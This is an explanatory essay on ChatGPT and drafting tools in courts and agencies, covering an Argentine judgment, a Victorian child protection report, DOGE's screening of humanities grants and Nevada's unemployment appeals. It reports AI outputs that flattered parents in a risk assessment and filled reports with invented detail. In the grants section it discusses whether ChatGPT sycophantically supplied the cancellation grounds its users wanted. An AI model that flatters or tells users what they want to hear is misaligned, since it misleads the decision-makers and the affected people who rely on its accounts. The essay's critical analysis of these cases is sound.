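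There are strong arguments for the Tribunal's approach. The quality of reasons doesn't depend on who first typed them, and a defendant who receives sound reasons can contest them on appeal. Judges have always been able to decide on instinct and rationalize afterwards, or to sign a clerk's draft unread, and appeal courts have never asked to see the clerk's notes. If they began asking for a judge's prompts, every losing party would want them. BarilocheOpina's *El 79% de las sentencias se elaboró con asistencia de IA* (2026) reported that administrative courts in neighbouring Río Negro drafted 3,461 of 4,373 rulings with AI help in the first half of 2026. In a province with that much use and no records, the chamber's reasoning could put thousands of rulings in doubt.

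But a language model can supply adequate reasons for a judgment that nobody made, and the Tribunal's test would let that judgment stand. Suppose two judges face the defence's objections in this case and produce identical texts. One goes through the police records and the dates, concludes that the differences did no damage and writes this down. The other types the objections into a chatbot, asks for a rejection and pastes the answer. An appeal court that looks only at stated reasons, however closely, must treat the two judgments alike, even though nobody considered the objections in the second.

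Comparing AI with other aids to deliberation doesn't solve the problem either. A treatise or a precedent may help a judge, but he still has to apply it to the facts. A chatbot can do that step for him and write the finished paragraph. A human clerk can do the same, so Giammalva Bonfigli thinks the concern should be whether anyone can verify that the judge critically examined the draft, rather than who wrote it.

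The Tribunal holds that human control must be "real, critical" and come before the judge issues the ruling, but also that nobody may require the judge to reveal what he used. A defendant can therefore hardly ever prove that a judge has broken this duty of control. Payalef's case had about as much evidence as anyone is likely to get without a confession, and the Tribunal still found that it did not show a tool had replaced the judge.

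The chamber's rule has its own enforcement problem, as Estefanía's remark about the stray line shows. Giammalva Bonfigli argues that it detects carelessness rather than delegation. A judge who lets a chatbot decide can delete the telltale line and leave no trace, so clean text doesn't show that he made the decision himself. The rule could even encourage concealment, since a judge who kept an honest record would be giving the defence material for an appeal. Under the Tribunal's rule, he can disclose AI use without endangering the judgment, but the rule gives him no incentive to do so.

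An appeal court could also ask the judge. Giammalva Bonfigli compares Payalef's case with one from Colombia, where a judge ruled for an autistic child in a dispute over therapy fees and included his questions to ChatGPT and its answers in the ruling. When Colombia's Constitutional Court asked him to explain, he said he had reached his decision before consulting the tool, and the court accepted this in 2024. Any judge could say the same, but in Esquel the appeal court could have compared Richeri's answer with the oral verdict. Neither Chubut court appears to have asked Richeri what he typed, and under the Tribunal's view of secret deliberation, he would not have had to answer.

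The Tribunal probably had the better case under the law as it stood. The Accord did not require a record, the code did not mention software, and a new trial is a drastic response to something the judge might have explained in five minutes. But the chamber saw the underlying problem more clearly. A short note of which tool a judge used, and for what, would not expose his deliberations. Río Negro's courts evidently keep some record of this kind, since they count their AI-assisted rulings, and La Pampa, another Argentine province, adopted a protocol in October 2026 requiring courts to label documents made with AI help. Such a note gives the defence a reason to check the passages most likely to contain a mistake like the one about the video, though it can't prove that a judge thought about the case.

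### The judge and the pending appeal

If breaking the AI rules does not void a judgment, discipline is the main way to enforce them. The chamber had sent Richeri's file to the Superior Tribunal, which supervises the province's judges. The AI Incident Database's *Argentine Court Reportedly Annuls Criminal Conviction After Judge Allegedly Used ChatGPT* (2025) records that the Tribunal opened an ethics investigation. In an article published in July 2026, Giammalva Bonfigli described the referral as still open, and no outcome seems to have become public since.

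On 19 November 2026, Chubut's Council of the Magistracy, which handles complaints against judges, shelved a separate complaint against Richeri by three lawyers. According to Diario Jornada's *El Consejo de la Magistratura archivó la denuncia contra el juez Richeri* (2026), they had accused him of selling litigation courses online, making improper remarks about his superiors on social media, failing to step aside from a case and abusing his disciplinary powers. The council found no misconduct. None of the accusations concerned AI, so the decision does not clear him over the Payalef judgment. He was still deciding criminal cases in September, when, according to Guajardo's *Un juez de Chubut aplicó «lenguaje claro» en un fallo por abuso* (2026), he convicted a man of abusing a girl in his care and attached a letter to her explaining the verdict.

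Payalef's conviction stands for now, but no appeal court has yet upheld it on the evidence. The chamber had annulled it without ruling on his lawyer's complaints. Zacchino explained that if the chamber ruled on them itself, it would be deciding them for the first time, and Payalef would lose his right to have a second court review the result. The Superior Tribunal disagreed and sent the complaints to a new panel of the chamber, which must follow the tribunal's ruling on AI. No decision from that panel seems to have become public by early December 2026. The panel cannot void the judgment merely because a chatbot helped to write point IV. It can still consider whether the footage and the expert's report were enough to convict Payalef, and take into account that the trial judge described a video as "played" when nobody had played it.

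## A child protection report written with ChatGPT

In Victoria, Australia, a child protection worker put ChatGPT's text into a report that a court reads before it rules. In the American and Argentine cases, the suspect text was in the ruling itself, where a lawyer or an appeal court could find it. The Victorian report, written around September 2023, concerned a young child whose parents faced charges over sexual offences, though not against the child. The state's privacy regulator, the Office of the Victorian Information Commissioner (OVIC), published its findings a year later in *Investigation into the use of ChatGPT by a Child Protection worker*.

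### The doll

Victoria's child protection service is part of the Department of Families, Fairness and Housing. When the service believes a child is unsafe at home, it applies to the Children's Court and submits a Protection Application Report. The worker who writes the report describes the family's history and strengths, assesses the risks to the child and makes a recommendation. The court relies on the report when it decides whether the child needs protection and what kind of order to make.

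The worker's team manager reviewed the report and signed it off before it went to the court. About a week later, on the day of another hearing, one of the department's legal staff read it, noticed the unusual language and the poor risk assessment, and suspected that the worker had used ChatGPT. The worker admitted it. The department withdrew the report, submitted a replacement, and informed OVIC and the people affected.

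One part of the report described how the father had used the child's doll for sexual purposes. The worst passage came later and presented the same doll as a strength of the family, because the parents had provided "age-appropriate toys". The department told OVIC that the report also played down sexually deviant and violent behaviour as "alleged misconduct". Other parts of the report had American spellings and sentences that made no sense.

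Nobody has recovered the chat, so any account of how ChatGPT produced the passage is a guess. The worker described using it to turn dot points into full paragraphs, and these reports include a discussion of the family's strengths. If the dot points for that discussion mentioned toys, a model would probably write something warm about them, and it may never have been given the passage about the father. OVIC blamed language models' inability to reason or understand context, which is too sweeping for current models. A current model given the whole report would probably notice the contradiction, but no model can take account of a page that the worker didn't paste in.

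The manager had the whole report, including both descriptions of the doll, and still missed the contradiction between them. So did the worker, who claimed to check and edit ChatGPT's output.

### What the worker entered

The worker denied entering any personal information into ChatGPT and claimed to have removed names first. OVIC concluded that this was probably untrue. The passages that read like ChatGPT's writing contained many names, and someone using the tool to save time was unlikely to have removed them all and then put them back. Colleagues also recalled the worker entering clients' names while showing them how to use ChatGPT.

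The department could not check, because ChatGPT stores conversations in the user's own account and an employer's logs record only that somebody visited the site. The worker had also resigned, which limited what the department could ask.

Colleagues on the team had known about the worker's use of ChatGPT for three or four months, perhaps longer, although the worker reported using it regularly for only about a month. OVIC does not say whether the manager who signed the report knew.

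### Why the outcome did not change

According to OVIC, the flaws in the report changed neither the service's decisions nor the court's. OVIC doesn't say why, but the timing is probably much of the reason. The service had judged the child to be at unacceptable risk within days of receiving the first concerns, and the court had removed the child under interim orders before the worker wrote the report. The report was meant to support the service's case for protection, and presumably still did so overall, even though some of its descriptions played down the risk. The department also replaced the report after about a week.

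ChatGPT therefore did not decide this child's case, although it could have affected the court's decision. But the service also appoints trained workers to assess risk themselves, and the doll passage suggests that the worker let ChatGPT do part of that assessment, which nobody had authorized.

### How an upstream document shapes a decision

A judge in a child protection case learns about the family largely from people who, unlike her, have visited the home, so she will take a sentence about attentive parents as a trained worker's observation. If a model wrote the sentence from a few notes, it may reflect only how the model tends to write. Another document from the same team, which the department suspected contained text from ChatGPT, praised a parent's "genuine care and unwavering dedication". A model could write that about almost any family, so the judge learns very little about this one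 from it.

The judge can't discount such a sentence, because nothing marks it as a model's. Even a careful judge may therefore base the order on an assessment that no person made. Checks on the judge's own use of AI will not help, because she has used none. She has no prompts to record, and a search of a legal database will find no fake cases. Officials who decide asylum claims from AI-written case summaries are in a similar position.

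The worker is often the last person handling the report who has seen the home, so the worker's check of the draft is the most valuable. Parents also know what happened there and can challenge the report in court, but they have little reason to challenge a mistake in their favour, and a young child can't challenge it. In this case, the correction had to come from the department's side.

A mistake could also count against the parents. Another passage that the department suspected ChatGPT had written describes a house with "mildew creeping up the walls" and a musty smell. OVIC gives it as an example of an unusual description but doesn't say whether anyone had seen the mildew. If a model added such a detail to a note about a messy house, the parents would have to disprove it against the word of a professional who had been there.

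Some courts have begun to set rules for the people who write these documents. In Australia's federal family courts, which are separate from Victoria's Children's Court, anyone who uses AI in a case should have the output independently verified. The rules are meant for private experts as well as lawyers, according to The Lawyer Mag's *FCFCOA practice direction on AI use lists obligations for all court users*.

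### A hundred suspected cases and 900 visitors

After the incident, senior staff reviewed all 796 cases that the worker's unit had handled over twelve months. In 100 of them, they found signs that somebody might have used ChatGPT for court reports, case notes, case plans or risk assessments. The worker admitted using ChatGPT for case notes, letters to clients and two court reports, and none of the worker's colleagues admitted using it.

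The figure of 100 is uncertain, and the true number could be well below or well above it. The reviewers looked for signs such as sophisticated language, excessive praise and American spelling. They often found it hard to tell whether a bad passage came from ChatGPT or from the unit's generally poor practice, and they sometimes disagreed. OVIC mentions no comparison with another unit, or with documents written before ChatGPT was released, which would have shown how often the same signs appear in human writing. The method would also miss any ChatGPT text that was plain and sensible.

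The reviewers concluded that none of the other documents distorted the assessment of risk as badly as the first report. OVIC agreed after reading nine examples the department supplied. In its formal reply, the department went further and claimed that the wider review had found no decisions affected by ChatGPT. But the paragraph it cites only compares how seriously the documents could have affected the risk assessments.

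In October 2024, Georgie Crozier, a state member of parliament, asked the minister for children, Lizzie Blandthorn, to guarantee that the department had identified every child protection document that might have been drafted with AI. Blandthorn called it "a perfectly valid question" and said she had asked the department the same thing (Parliament of Victoria, *Child protection*, 2024). She did not give the guarantee, and the department's records were unlikely to support one.

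The department also searched its logs for July to December 2023. Nearly 900 employees, almost 13% of a workforce of about 7,000, had opened the ChatGPT website on a department device. This count includes visitors who may have only translated a sentence, and it leaves out anyone who used a private phone. In April 2024, the department emailed these employees to ask for examples of "constructive and safe use". Ten replied, with uses such as translation and writing an Outlook macro, but an employee who had drafted a risk assessment with ChatGPT had little reason to answer.

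### Why the department was responsible

Victoria's privacy law requires public bodies to take reasonable steps to keep personal information accurate and to protect it from unauthorized disclosure. The duty to prevent disclosure clearly covers typing a family's details into ChatGPT. The accuracy duty also covers ChatGPT's answers, because the regulator treats generating information about a person as collecting it, a position repeated in OVIC's *Use of publicly available Generative AI tools in the Victorian public sector* (2026). The privacy regulator examined the child's risk assessment because the flattering account of the parents therefore counted as inaccurate personal information.

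The department pointed to its general policy on acceptable use of technology, which it said the worker had breached in several ways, and to its training on privacy and human rights. OVIC replied that staff could not be expected to work out from general rules whether or how they could use a new kind of tool. In May 2023, the department had held three sessions on the risks of generative AI, but only for managers and leaders. It had no specific rule on generative AI tools and did not block them. It issued guidance on 25 October 2023, about a month too late for the child protection report. In it, the department warned staff against using AI for child protection queries but also told them to do their own risk assessment, which OVIC thought weakened the warning.

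The department did fail to prepare its staff, but ignorance of AI explains only part of what went wrong. Nobody needs a course on language models to see that this doll was not evidence of good parenting. OVIC ordered six actions in September 2024, and none of them concerns how managers review reports before signing them. Four deal with staff access to AI tools:

- an instruction to child protection staff not to use web-based AI text tools at work
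- a block on fifteen named tools, including ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grammarly
- regular scans for similar new tools, so that the department could block those too
- controls to keep child protection staff from using Microsoft 365 Copilot, the AI assistant in Microsoft's office software

The other two required the department to confirm that it had done all this and to report every six months on how well it was working. The blocks, scans and Copilot controls had to be in place by 5 November 2024 and stay until 5 November 2026, though the department could apply to have them lifted early if it had strong evidence of better safeguards. The order exempted AI features within common search engines, and a block on the department's network does not cover a worker's own phone. The order also did not address the worker's reasons for using ChatGPT, which were to save time and to write more professionally.

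As of early December 2026, neither the regulator nor the department seems to have announced whether the blocks ended on schedule, continued voluntarily or were replaced by a new order. The original order no longer requires the department to maintain them. However, the instruction to staff has no end date, and OVIC still advises public bodies to keep personal information out of publicly available AI tools. Putting a family's details into the free version of ChatGPT would therefore probably still breach the privacy rules. Separate guidance covers AI tools that a department buys for its own secure systems.

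A new order would presumably require a new finding of a serious, repeated or flagrant breach, and the regulator has become less inclined to pursue one. In February 2026, the Information Commissioner, Sean Morrison, told a parliamentary committee that his office now made more use of preliminary inquiries because a full investigation can take six months or a year (Parliament of Victoria, *Performance of the Victorian Integrity Agencies 2023/24 and 2024/25*, 2026).

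### A use-of-force report from one sentence and some pictures

Unlike the Victorian investigators, who had no recording of the family to compare with the report, US federal judge Sara Ellis had video when she examined how immigration agents had used force in the Chicago area. In a footnote to a 223-page opinion in November 2025, she described body-camera footage of an agent who gave ChatGPT a brief sentence and several images and asked it to compile a narrative for a report. Ellis wrote that this use of ChatGPT undermined the agents' credibility and "may explain the inaccuracy of these reports" (Lauer, 2025, *ICE agents using AI ‘may explain the inaccuracy of these reports’*).

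Ellis had noted discrepancies between the official accounts and the footage, but wrote only that ChatGPT "may explain" them, not that it caused them. Agents can write inaccurate reports without help. It is also unclear whether this agent had permission to use ChatGPT, or whether the Department of Homeland Security had a policy on AI, because the department did not answer the Associated Press's questions.

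If the agent filed what ChatGPT wrote, the report was worth even less than the one in Victoria. American courts judge whether force was reasonable largely from the perspective of the officer who used it, so the report has to record what that officer saw and thought. One sentence can't contain much of that, so ChatGPT has to make up the rest. It will tend to write what such reports usually contain, an officer perceiving a threat and responding sensibly. Anyone who reads the report to decide whether the agent acted reasonably is then reading ChatGPT's account of how a reasonable agent would act. Ian Adams, a criminologist at the University of South Carolina, told Lauer that giving ChatGPT so little amounts to "begging it to make up facts".

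Companies such as Axon, which makes body cameras, sell their own report-drafting tools to police. These work mostly from the camera's audio, because the companies consider programs that interpret images too unreliable. A draft based on audio at least starts from a record of the event, but the officer still has to add what he saw and why he used force.

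## ChatGPT and the cancelled US humanities grants

Two American officials used ChatGPT to help cancel more than 1,400 research and arts grants worth over $100 million. Their prompt and many of ChatGPT's answers became evidence in court, whereas nobody has recovered the chats behind the Argentine judgment or the Victorian report. The grants came from the National Endowment for the Humanities (NEH), a federal agency that pays for scholarship, archives, museums and films. The officials worked for the Department of Government Efficiency (DOGE), which President Trump had created in January 2025 to cut spending, and they cancelled the grants in the first days of April.

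On 7 May 2026, Judge McMahon ruled in New York that the cancellation was unconstitutional and that DOGE had no power to carry it out (*Opinion and Order Granting Plaintiffs’ Motion for Summary Judgment*). She did so without a trial because she found that emails, spreadsheets and sworn testimony left no real dispute about the important facts.

### The staff ratings and the second pass

By law, the NEH's chair awards grants after an advisory council reviews the applications. In practice, outside experts and staff review them before the council does. Cancellations were very rare. Adam Wolfson, a senior official, could recall only a couple in about twenty years at the agency, and those involved grantees who had broken the terms of their grants.

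In January 2025, Trump ordered agencies to end, as far as the law allowed, grants connected with diversity, equity and inclusion (DEI), environmental justice and "gender ideology". NEH staff went through every grant made since President Biden took office in January 2021. They rated each grant's connection with these subjects as high, medium, low or "N/A" (not applicable).

On 12 March, Justin Fox and Nate Cavanaugh of DOGE met the NEH's acting chair, Michael McDonald. Fox and Cavanaugh were in their twenties and had never worked in government. Fox had already searched grant descriptions for words such as "gay", "tribal" and "equality", and sorted the results under the headings "Craziest Grants" and "Other Bad Grants". The next day, Wolfson sent them the staff ratings.

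According to the American Council of Learned Societies' *Plaintiffs’ Statement of Undisputed Material Facts* (2026), a filing by the scholars and writers who sued, Fox marked every grant that staff had flagged as DEI. He then ran ChatGPT over the 1,162 grants that staff had rated N/A. Because he rechecked only the grants that staff had cleared, the second review could mark more grants but could not correct any that staff had wrongly flagged. Fox testified that he was looking for more grants to put "on the road to termination".

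### The prompt

For each grant, Fox gave ChatGPT the short description from the agency's spreadsheet and the same instructions. He asked, "Does the following relate at all to DEI?" and requested a factual answer "in less than 120 characters", starting with "Yes." or "No." and then a brief explanation. He also told ChatGPT to avoid the phrases "this initiative" and "this description".

The "relate at all" wording in the ChatGPT prompt set a much lower bar than the question put to NEH staff, which was whether a grant *promoted* DEI. A history of segregation relates to race whatever its author thinks about diversity programs. Fox did not define DEI and admitted he was unsure how ChatGPT interpreted the term. Neither he nor Cavanaugh read the grant applications, so ChatGPT had only a few sentences on each project.

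The format made matters worse. Unless a model works through the question first, it outputs "Yes" or "No" and then writes an explanation to fit that answer. The 120-character limit, about twenty words, left little room to express doubt.

The banned phrases suggest that Fox had read some early answers and found them repetitive. If so, he adjusted the style of the answers but did not define the key term. Some answers in evidence break his rules, including one that begins "Yes. This description highlights" and runs to nearly 180 characters.

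### Plastics and whales

That overlong answer was about *How the City Became Plastic*, a history of how the plastics industry persuaded and pressured American cities to rewrite their building and waste codes between 1950 and 1980. ChatGPT explained that the industry had influenced officials to favor plastics, which affected waste management and infrastructure codes, and then added "#DEI".

The summary is accurate, but it has a hashtag instead of an argument linking it to DEI. Unlike an invented court case, this mistake would not have shown up in a fact-check. Finding it required someone to read the sentence and ask what it had to do with diversity, equity or inclusion.

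Another grant would have helped the Whaling Museum & Education Center present whaling history and design a pavilion around a full-size whale skeleton. The description mentioned an "inclusive" experience for visitors, and ChatGPT replied that this was "aligned with DEI principles". McMahon wondered whether the whales were the marginalized group, but the answer is less silly than she makes it sound. A literal-minded reader who is asked whether a text relates at all to inclusion might well say yes if it contains the word "inclusive".

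The plastics answer was wrong on almost any reading of the question, and a better model would probably have got it right. But a better model might have given the same answer about the whaling museum, because much of the fault there was in the question.

### How the acting chair lost the decision

Fox combined ChatGPT's answers with the staff ratings in a spreadsheet that marked 1,057 grants as DEI. For grants that staff had flagged, the "DEI Rationale" column recorded only that the NEH had identified DEI involvement. For the others, Fox pasted in ChatGPT's explanation word for word. The total therefore covers both groups and is not a count of ChatGPT's "Yes" answers.

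McDonald received the list without knowing that a model had written any of it. He later testified that he did not consider AI an appropriate tool for choosing grants to cancel. On 31 March, Fox told him that DOGE was "getting pressure from the top" and would prefer him to remain on its side. Cavanaugh testified that the White House had not applied any such pressure and that the message was a tactic to speed things up.

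The next day, McDonald replied that the projects his staff had rated N/A were "harmless". He urged Fox to spare any grant whose rationale made clear that it had no DEI component. But he conceded that "it's your decision on whether to discontinue funding any of the projects". Fox and Cavanaugh rejected his recommendation.

They also reviewed about 400 grants from the Biden years that neither staff nor ChatGPT had flagged. According to the American Council of Learned Societies, they presumed these grants were wasteful unless the grants aligned with the new administration. Only about 40 grants survived, most of them archival projects such as the papers of George Washington and Thomas Jefferson.

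Fox drafted the notices with a DOGE lawyer, typed "/s/ Michael McDonald" at the bottom and sent them from an email account outside the agency's official system. He had been in government for less than a month. The notices stated, in nearly identical words, that the grants no longer served the agency's priorities and that the grantees had materially failed to comply with the grant terms. DOGE had not checked whether any grantee had failed to comply. The notices did not mention DEI or give grantees the rationales recorded for their projects on the spreadsheet.

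Congress gave power over grants to the NEH's chair, but DOGE took it from him while keeping his name on the letters. Fox then handed part of the sorting to ChatGPT. Fox had no authority to delegate this work, because it was not his to do. Trump had ordered DOGE to advise agencies, and the government's lawyers had told the Supreme Court that DOGE's authority was "purely advisory".

### What ChatGPT's answers changed

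If ChatGPT had answered "No" about the plastics history, the grant would probably still have been cancelled. Cavanaugh confirmed that no grant related to DEI could be on the list to keep, so the 40 or so grants that survived presumably came from the roughly 400 that nobody had flagged. On those figures, a "No" raised a grant's chance of survival from zero to about one in ten.

For most grants, the officials, not ChatGPT, had largely settled the outcome when they set out to clear away the Biden-era grants, which McDonald described as wanting "a clean slate". ChatGPT's "Yes" may have been decisive for some projects that resembled the grants that were kept. Two that might otherwise have been spared are an edition of the surviving inscribed laws of ancient Rome, flagged because it "contributes to understanding Roman history and law", and the restoration of a Dutch colonial house in Albany, flagged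 because it celebrated Dutch colonial culture.

McDonald's email shows how little the cancellations depended on ChatGPT's rationales. He read the rationales as if somebody had thought about each grant, noticed that some didn't support cancellation, and asked DOGE to drop those cancellations. If the decisions had depended on the rationales, DOGE should have agreed at least occasionally. McMahon found that the government could not name one grant that Fox had spared because he disagreed with ChatGPT's reasoning.

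To a large extent, then, ChatGPT was justifying a result that its users already wanted. Fox testified that he used it "to highlight why" a grant might relate to DEI, so he was asking for reasons on only one side. But he also called its answers an "intermediary step", and ChatGPT did work partly as a filter, since it did not flag every grant and DOGE dealt with the unflagged ones separately.

ChatGPT also made it easy to produce a reason for every grant. Someone writing 1,162 rationales by hand would have reached the plastics history, tried to connect it with DEI and probably got stuck, as a judge does when an opinion "won't write". He might have left the cell blank, and McDonald would have seen that DOGE had no reason. ChatGPT filled the cell, and the completed column looked like the result of a review that nobody had done.

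### Did ChatGPT tell its users what they wanted to hear?

McMahon thought it "would hardly be surprising" if ChatGPT had inferred from the repeated requests that DOGE wanted grounds for cancellation, and had supplied them to satisfy its users. She offered this as a suggestion, citing the lack of reasoning in many of the answers, and the grantees did not need it to be true to win.

The suggestion is plausible because language models tend to agree with their users, which researchers call sycophancy. But the repetition could have affected ChatGPT's answers only if Fox entered many grants in one conversation or ChatGPT had access to his earlier conversations. The opinion does not establish either. If neither was true, ChatGPT would have had only the wording of the prompt to respond to, and the prompt did not mention cancelling anything.

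The "No" answers also count against a strong version of the theory. If all of the roughly 400 unflagged grants were among the 1,162 that Fox put to ChatGPT, it answered "No" about a third of the time. A model that strongly tailored its answers to Fox's wishes should have flagged more grants. The question's low threshold and its failure to define DEI could explain many of the bad answers, even if ChatGPT inferred nothing about what Fox wanted.

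An experiment could help distinguish the two explanations. Someone could give the same version of ChatGPT the same descriptions and a definition of DEI, once on behalf of an official looking for grants to cancel and once on behalf of an official looking for grants to protect. If the answers changed with the official's aim, that would be good evidence of sycophancy. The opinion doesn't describe such a test.

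### From 27 documents to 3,700

Grantees and scholarly associations sued in May 2025 but did not learn for months that DOGE had used ChatGPT. A court reviewing an agency's decision normally works from the administrative record, meaning everything the decision-makers considered. The government produced 27 documents as that record, all from the NEH. None showed who had chosen which grants to cancel or by what criteria, and none mentioned a language model.

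In December 2025, McMahon ruled that the record was incomplete. She ordered the government to add to it and allowed discovery, the stage of a lawsuit in which each side can demand documents and question witnesses under oath. The government then produced about 3,700 more documents, including the spreadsheet of ChatGPT's answers, and the grantees' lawyers questioned Fox, Cavanaugh, McDonald and Wolfson. McMahon concluded that the government had not searched for records in good faith the first time.

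In 2025, before discovery, the judge temporarily blocked the cancellation on free-speech grounds, but thought the grantees had not shown that they were likely to prove DOGE had exceeded its powers. Once she had the emails and testimony from discovery, she ruled for the grantees on that point as well.

Some evidence is permanently lost because the officials had used Signal, a messaging app, with messages set to delete themselves. The judge declined to penalize the government, because the grantees had won without the messages and had not proved that anyone deleted them to keep them out of the lawsuit.

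Without the lawsuit, the use of ChatGPT might never have become public. Nothing in the notices indicated it, and the acting chair did not know about it. A single grantee who had lost a few thousand dollars would have had little reason to pay for months of litigation just to find out how DOGE had made its list.

### The court's three grounds

The first ground is that DOGE had no legal authority over the grants. The government argued that McDonald had made the decision, and he testified that he "was the final decider". McMahon did not believe this, because McDonald had emailed Fox that the decision was DOGE's, the DOGE officials had overruled him, and he could not explain why some grants survived and others did not. Wolfson, the government's own witness, found the email "hard to reconcile" with the claim that McDonald had decided.

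A judge usually needs a trial to settle a conflict between witnesses, but she may disregard testimony that the rest of the record flatly contradicts. McMahon relied on that exception. The government could challenge her use of it on appeal, though McDonald's email makes that argument hard to win.

The second ground is freedom of speech. NEH grants pay for the grantees' own expression, and the government may not withdraw them because it dislikes the grantees' viewpoint or associates them with a previous president. The government correctly replied that it need not subsidize every opinion, and Congress can limit what a program will fund. But Congress had told the NEH to support work reflecting "the diversity and richness of our American cultural heritage", including the culture of minority and tribal communities, so DOGE was punishing grantees for work that the law expressly encouraged.

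The third ground, equal protection, forbids the government from treating people differently because of race, religion or sex without a very strong justification. ChatGPT's answers were especially damaging here. It answered "Yes" for a discussion series about Chinese American veterans because the project recognized their contributions, but "No" for a program in which veterans and other West Texans would discuss war literature, because that one "focuses on veterans". Fox had not told ChatGPT to treat the two groups differently.

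The government argued that any such bias was ChatGPT's and not its own. McMahon rejected this argument, comparing it to the comedian Flip Wilson's line "The devil made me do it". DOGE had chosen the tool, written the question and copied the answers into its lists. She called ChatGPT "the Government's chosen instrument" and held that when officials adopt a model's classifications in an official act, they become the government's classifications. She also noted that lawyers who file briefs with invented cases do not escape punishment by blaming the software.

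The holding doesn't depend on whether Fox read the answers. McMahon found no evidence that he had reviewed them in any meaningful way, but she also relied on his testimony that he agreed with them. When a lawyer asked Fox why a documentary about the Colfax Massacre, an attack on Black Americans during Reconstruction, counted as DEI, he said it was "focused on a singular race". He gave this testimony long after the cancellations, so his agreement is weak evidence that he had considered the grant at the time, and better evidence that his own idea of DEI was close to ChatGPT's loose one.

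The government was legally responsible whether Fox had rubber-stamped the answers or agreed with them. It also did not matter whether the answers were right, since a grantee who lost money because officials thought her project expressed a forbidden viewpoint was wronged even if it expressed none. The court therefore did not have to work out which of more than a thousand grants really concerned DEI.

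### The appeal and the money

The case is now before the Second Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers New York. The court is considering whether the cancellations violated equal protection, according to *American Council of Learned Societies v. McDonald*, a case page by the Constitutional Accountability Center, an advocacy group. No decision seems to be public as of early December 2026.

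The ruling could be overturned for reasons unrelated to ChatGPT. The government argued that disputes over grant money belong in the Court of Federal Claims, which hears claims for payment against the United States. In two emergency orders in 2025, the Supreme Court accepted versions of this argument in other grant cases. McMahon distinguished those cases because these grantees were asking her to enforce constitutional limits, not to order payment. If the Second Circuit disagrees, it could set aside her judgment without deciding who is responsible for a model's classifications.

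Her order requires the government to withdraw the cancellation notices and forbids it from using them as grounds to spend the money elsewhere. But it does not require immediate payment, and it is unclear how many grantees have received their money since. For some grantees, the time set aside for the work has passed. Katalin Balog, a philosopher at Rutgers University, had a $60,000 grant for a book on consciousness. According to her complaint, the grant required her to take leave from teaching, and DOGE cancelled it when she had received only part of the money. The grant was due to run until the end of 2025, four months before the ruling.

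## Drafting tools in benefit appeals and asylum claims

DOGE's officials had no authority to cancel the grants, so they could not delegate it to ChatGPT. Agencies that rule on unemployment appeals and immigration claims do have the authority to decide them, and some have openly bought or built language-model tools for their staff. These agencies allow employees to use the tools to summarize a file or draft a ruling, but require an employee to make the decision, so using the tools breaks no rule. If a draft determines the outcome, the most likely reason is that the employee had too many files to do much more than sign it.

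### From hearing to ruling in Nevada

Someone who loses a decision on unemployment benefits in Nevada can appeal to a referee, a state employee who holds a hearing and then has 30 days to issue a written ruling. The state's employment department, known as DETR, had more appeals than its referees could hear. It began working with Google on a drafting tool in September 2023, according to Route Fifty's *Nevada turns to AI to speed up unemployment appeals* (2025). A state board approved the contract in August 2024. Gizmodo's *Google’s AI Will Help Decide Whether Unemployed Workers Get Benefits* described the planned process soon afterwards:

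1. The referee holds the hearing by video, and software transcribes it.
2. A Google model takes in the transcript and the evidence, and retrieves relevant material from a database of Nevada unemployment law and past appeals.
3. The model drafts a decision to approve, deny or modify the claim, with an analysis.
4. A referee reviews the draft and, if she agrees with it, signs and issues it.
5. If she disagrees, she revises it, and the department investigates the discrepancy.

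The model therefore proposes the result as well as the reasons. A referee who held the hearing has a real safeguard, because she heard the witnesses herself and can check the draft against what they said. But she can accept the draft by signing it, whereas if she disagrees she has to rewrite it, which prompts an investigation. The department presumably wants to find faults in the tool, not in the referee, but on a busy day she may still prefer to sign.

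In 2024, a referee took three hours on average to produce a ruling, and officials expected the tool to produce one in five minutes, according to Engadget's *Nevada will use Google AI to process a backlog of unemployment cases*. By March 2026, officials estimated that a ruling took anywhere from 10 minutes to several hours without AI, and would take five minutes with the tool plus 10 to 30 minutes for human review, according to The Nevada Independent's *Nevada will use AI for unemployment appeals. Some lawmakers are skeptical*. On those figures, the simplest appeals would take longer with the tool. The savings would come from complicated appeals, where a half-hour review would replace several hours of work, but careful reading matters most in those appeals.

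Morgan Shah, a lawyer for claimants at Nevada Legal Services, told Gizmodo early on that the department would get the savings it wanted only "if the review is very cursory". That slightly overstates the problem, because a referee who remembers the hearing can probably check a good draft faster than she could write one. But the time saved on writing probably doesn't account for the whole difference between three hours and half an hour.

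Shah's colleague Elizabeth Carmona pointed out that a Nevada court cannot replace a referee's view of the facts with its own. If a model invents a fact and the referee signs the ruling, the claimant may be unable to get it corrected in court. An invented fact with no basis in the transcript should be easier to challenge than a slight distortion of what a witness said.

The contract required the tool to produce decisions that state workers judged correct nine times out of ten, though DETR's director, Christopher Sewell, wanted a somewhat higher rate. A tool that just met the standard would produce 100 wrong drafts in every 1,000 appeals, and the referees would have to catch them. In tests on old appeals, the tool sometimes cited the wrong Nevada law and did not gather information from every document. Sewell said the department had fixed both problems. Referees can catch a wrong citation by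 looking up the statute, but they can't tell from the draft alone whether the tool skipped a document.

The agency also claimed results before it had put the tool into use. In its award entry *Transforming Public Service* (2025), Nevada DETR claimed that the tool had cut response times by up to 75% and made decisions more consistent. But in March 2026, The Nevada Independent reported that the department was still testing the tool on old appeals and planned to start using it within weeks, after disappointing accuracy had delayed the launch. Any savings must therefore have come from tests, not from pending appeals.

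DETR has since begun using the tool, according to Route Fifty's *Nevada lawmakers propose oversight for state, local agencies using AI* (2026). On 27 August, a legislative committee approved a request for a bill on transparency and bias in automated decisions. Senator Dina Neal, who proposed it, complained that departments had adopted AI "without statutory action", and had earlier objected that DETR does not need claimants' consent to use the tool. The legislature will take up the bill in the session beginning in February 2027. As of early December 2026, the department does not seem to have published how many rulings it has issued using the tool or how often referees changed the drafts.

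### What a quota does to reading time

Suppose a caseworker has a quota of four cases in an eight-hour day, which gives her 120 minutes for each. Her agency introduces a drafting tool, a trial finds that it halves handling time, and managers double the quota to eight. These numbers are invented. Nevada's department and the British and Canadian ones discussed below don't seem to have published a target tied to a language model.

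| Minutes per case | Before the tool | With the tool and the new quota |
|---|---|---|
| Writing the decision | 40 | 0 |
| Checking and correcting the draft | 0 | 15 |
| Routine tasks, such as recording the result | 10 | 10 |
| Reading the file | 70 | 35 |
| Total | 120 | 60 |

Her reading time falls by half, although the tool was meant to reduce her writing time. For a 50-page interview transcript, she now has 42 seconds per page instead of 84. Any extra minute she spends correcting the draft reduces the 35 minutes she has for reading.

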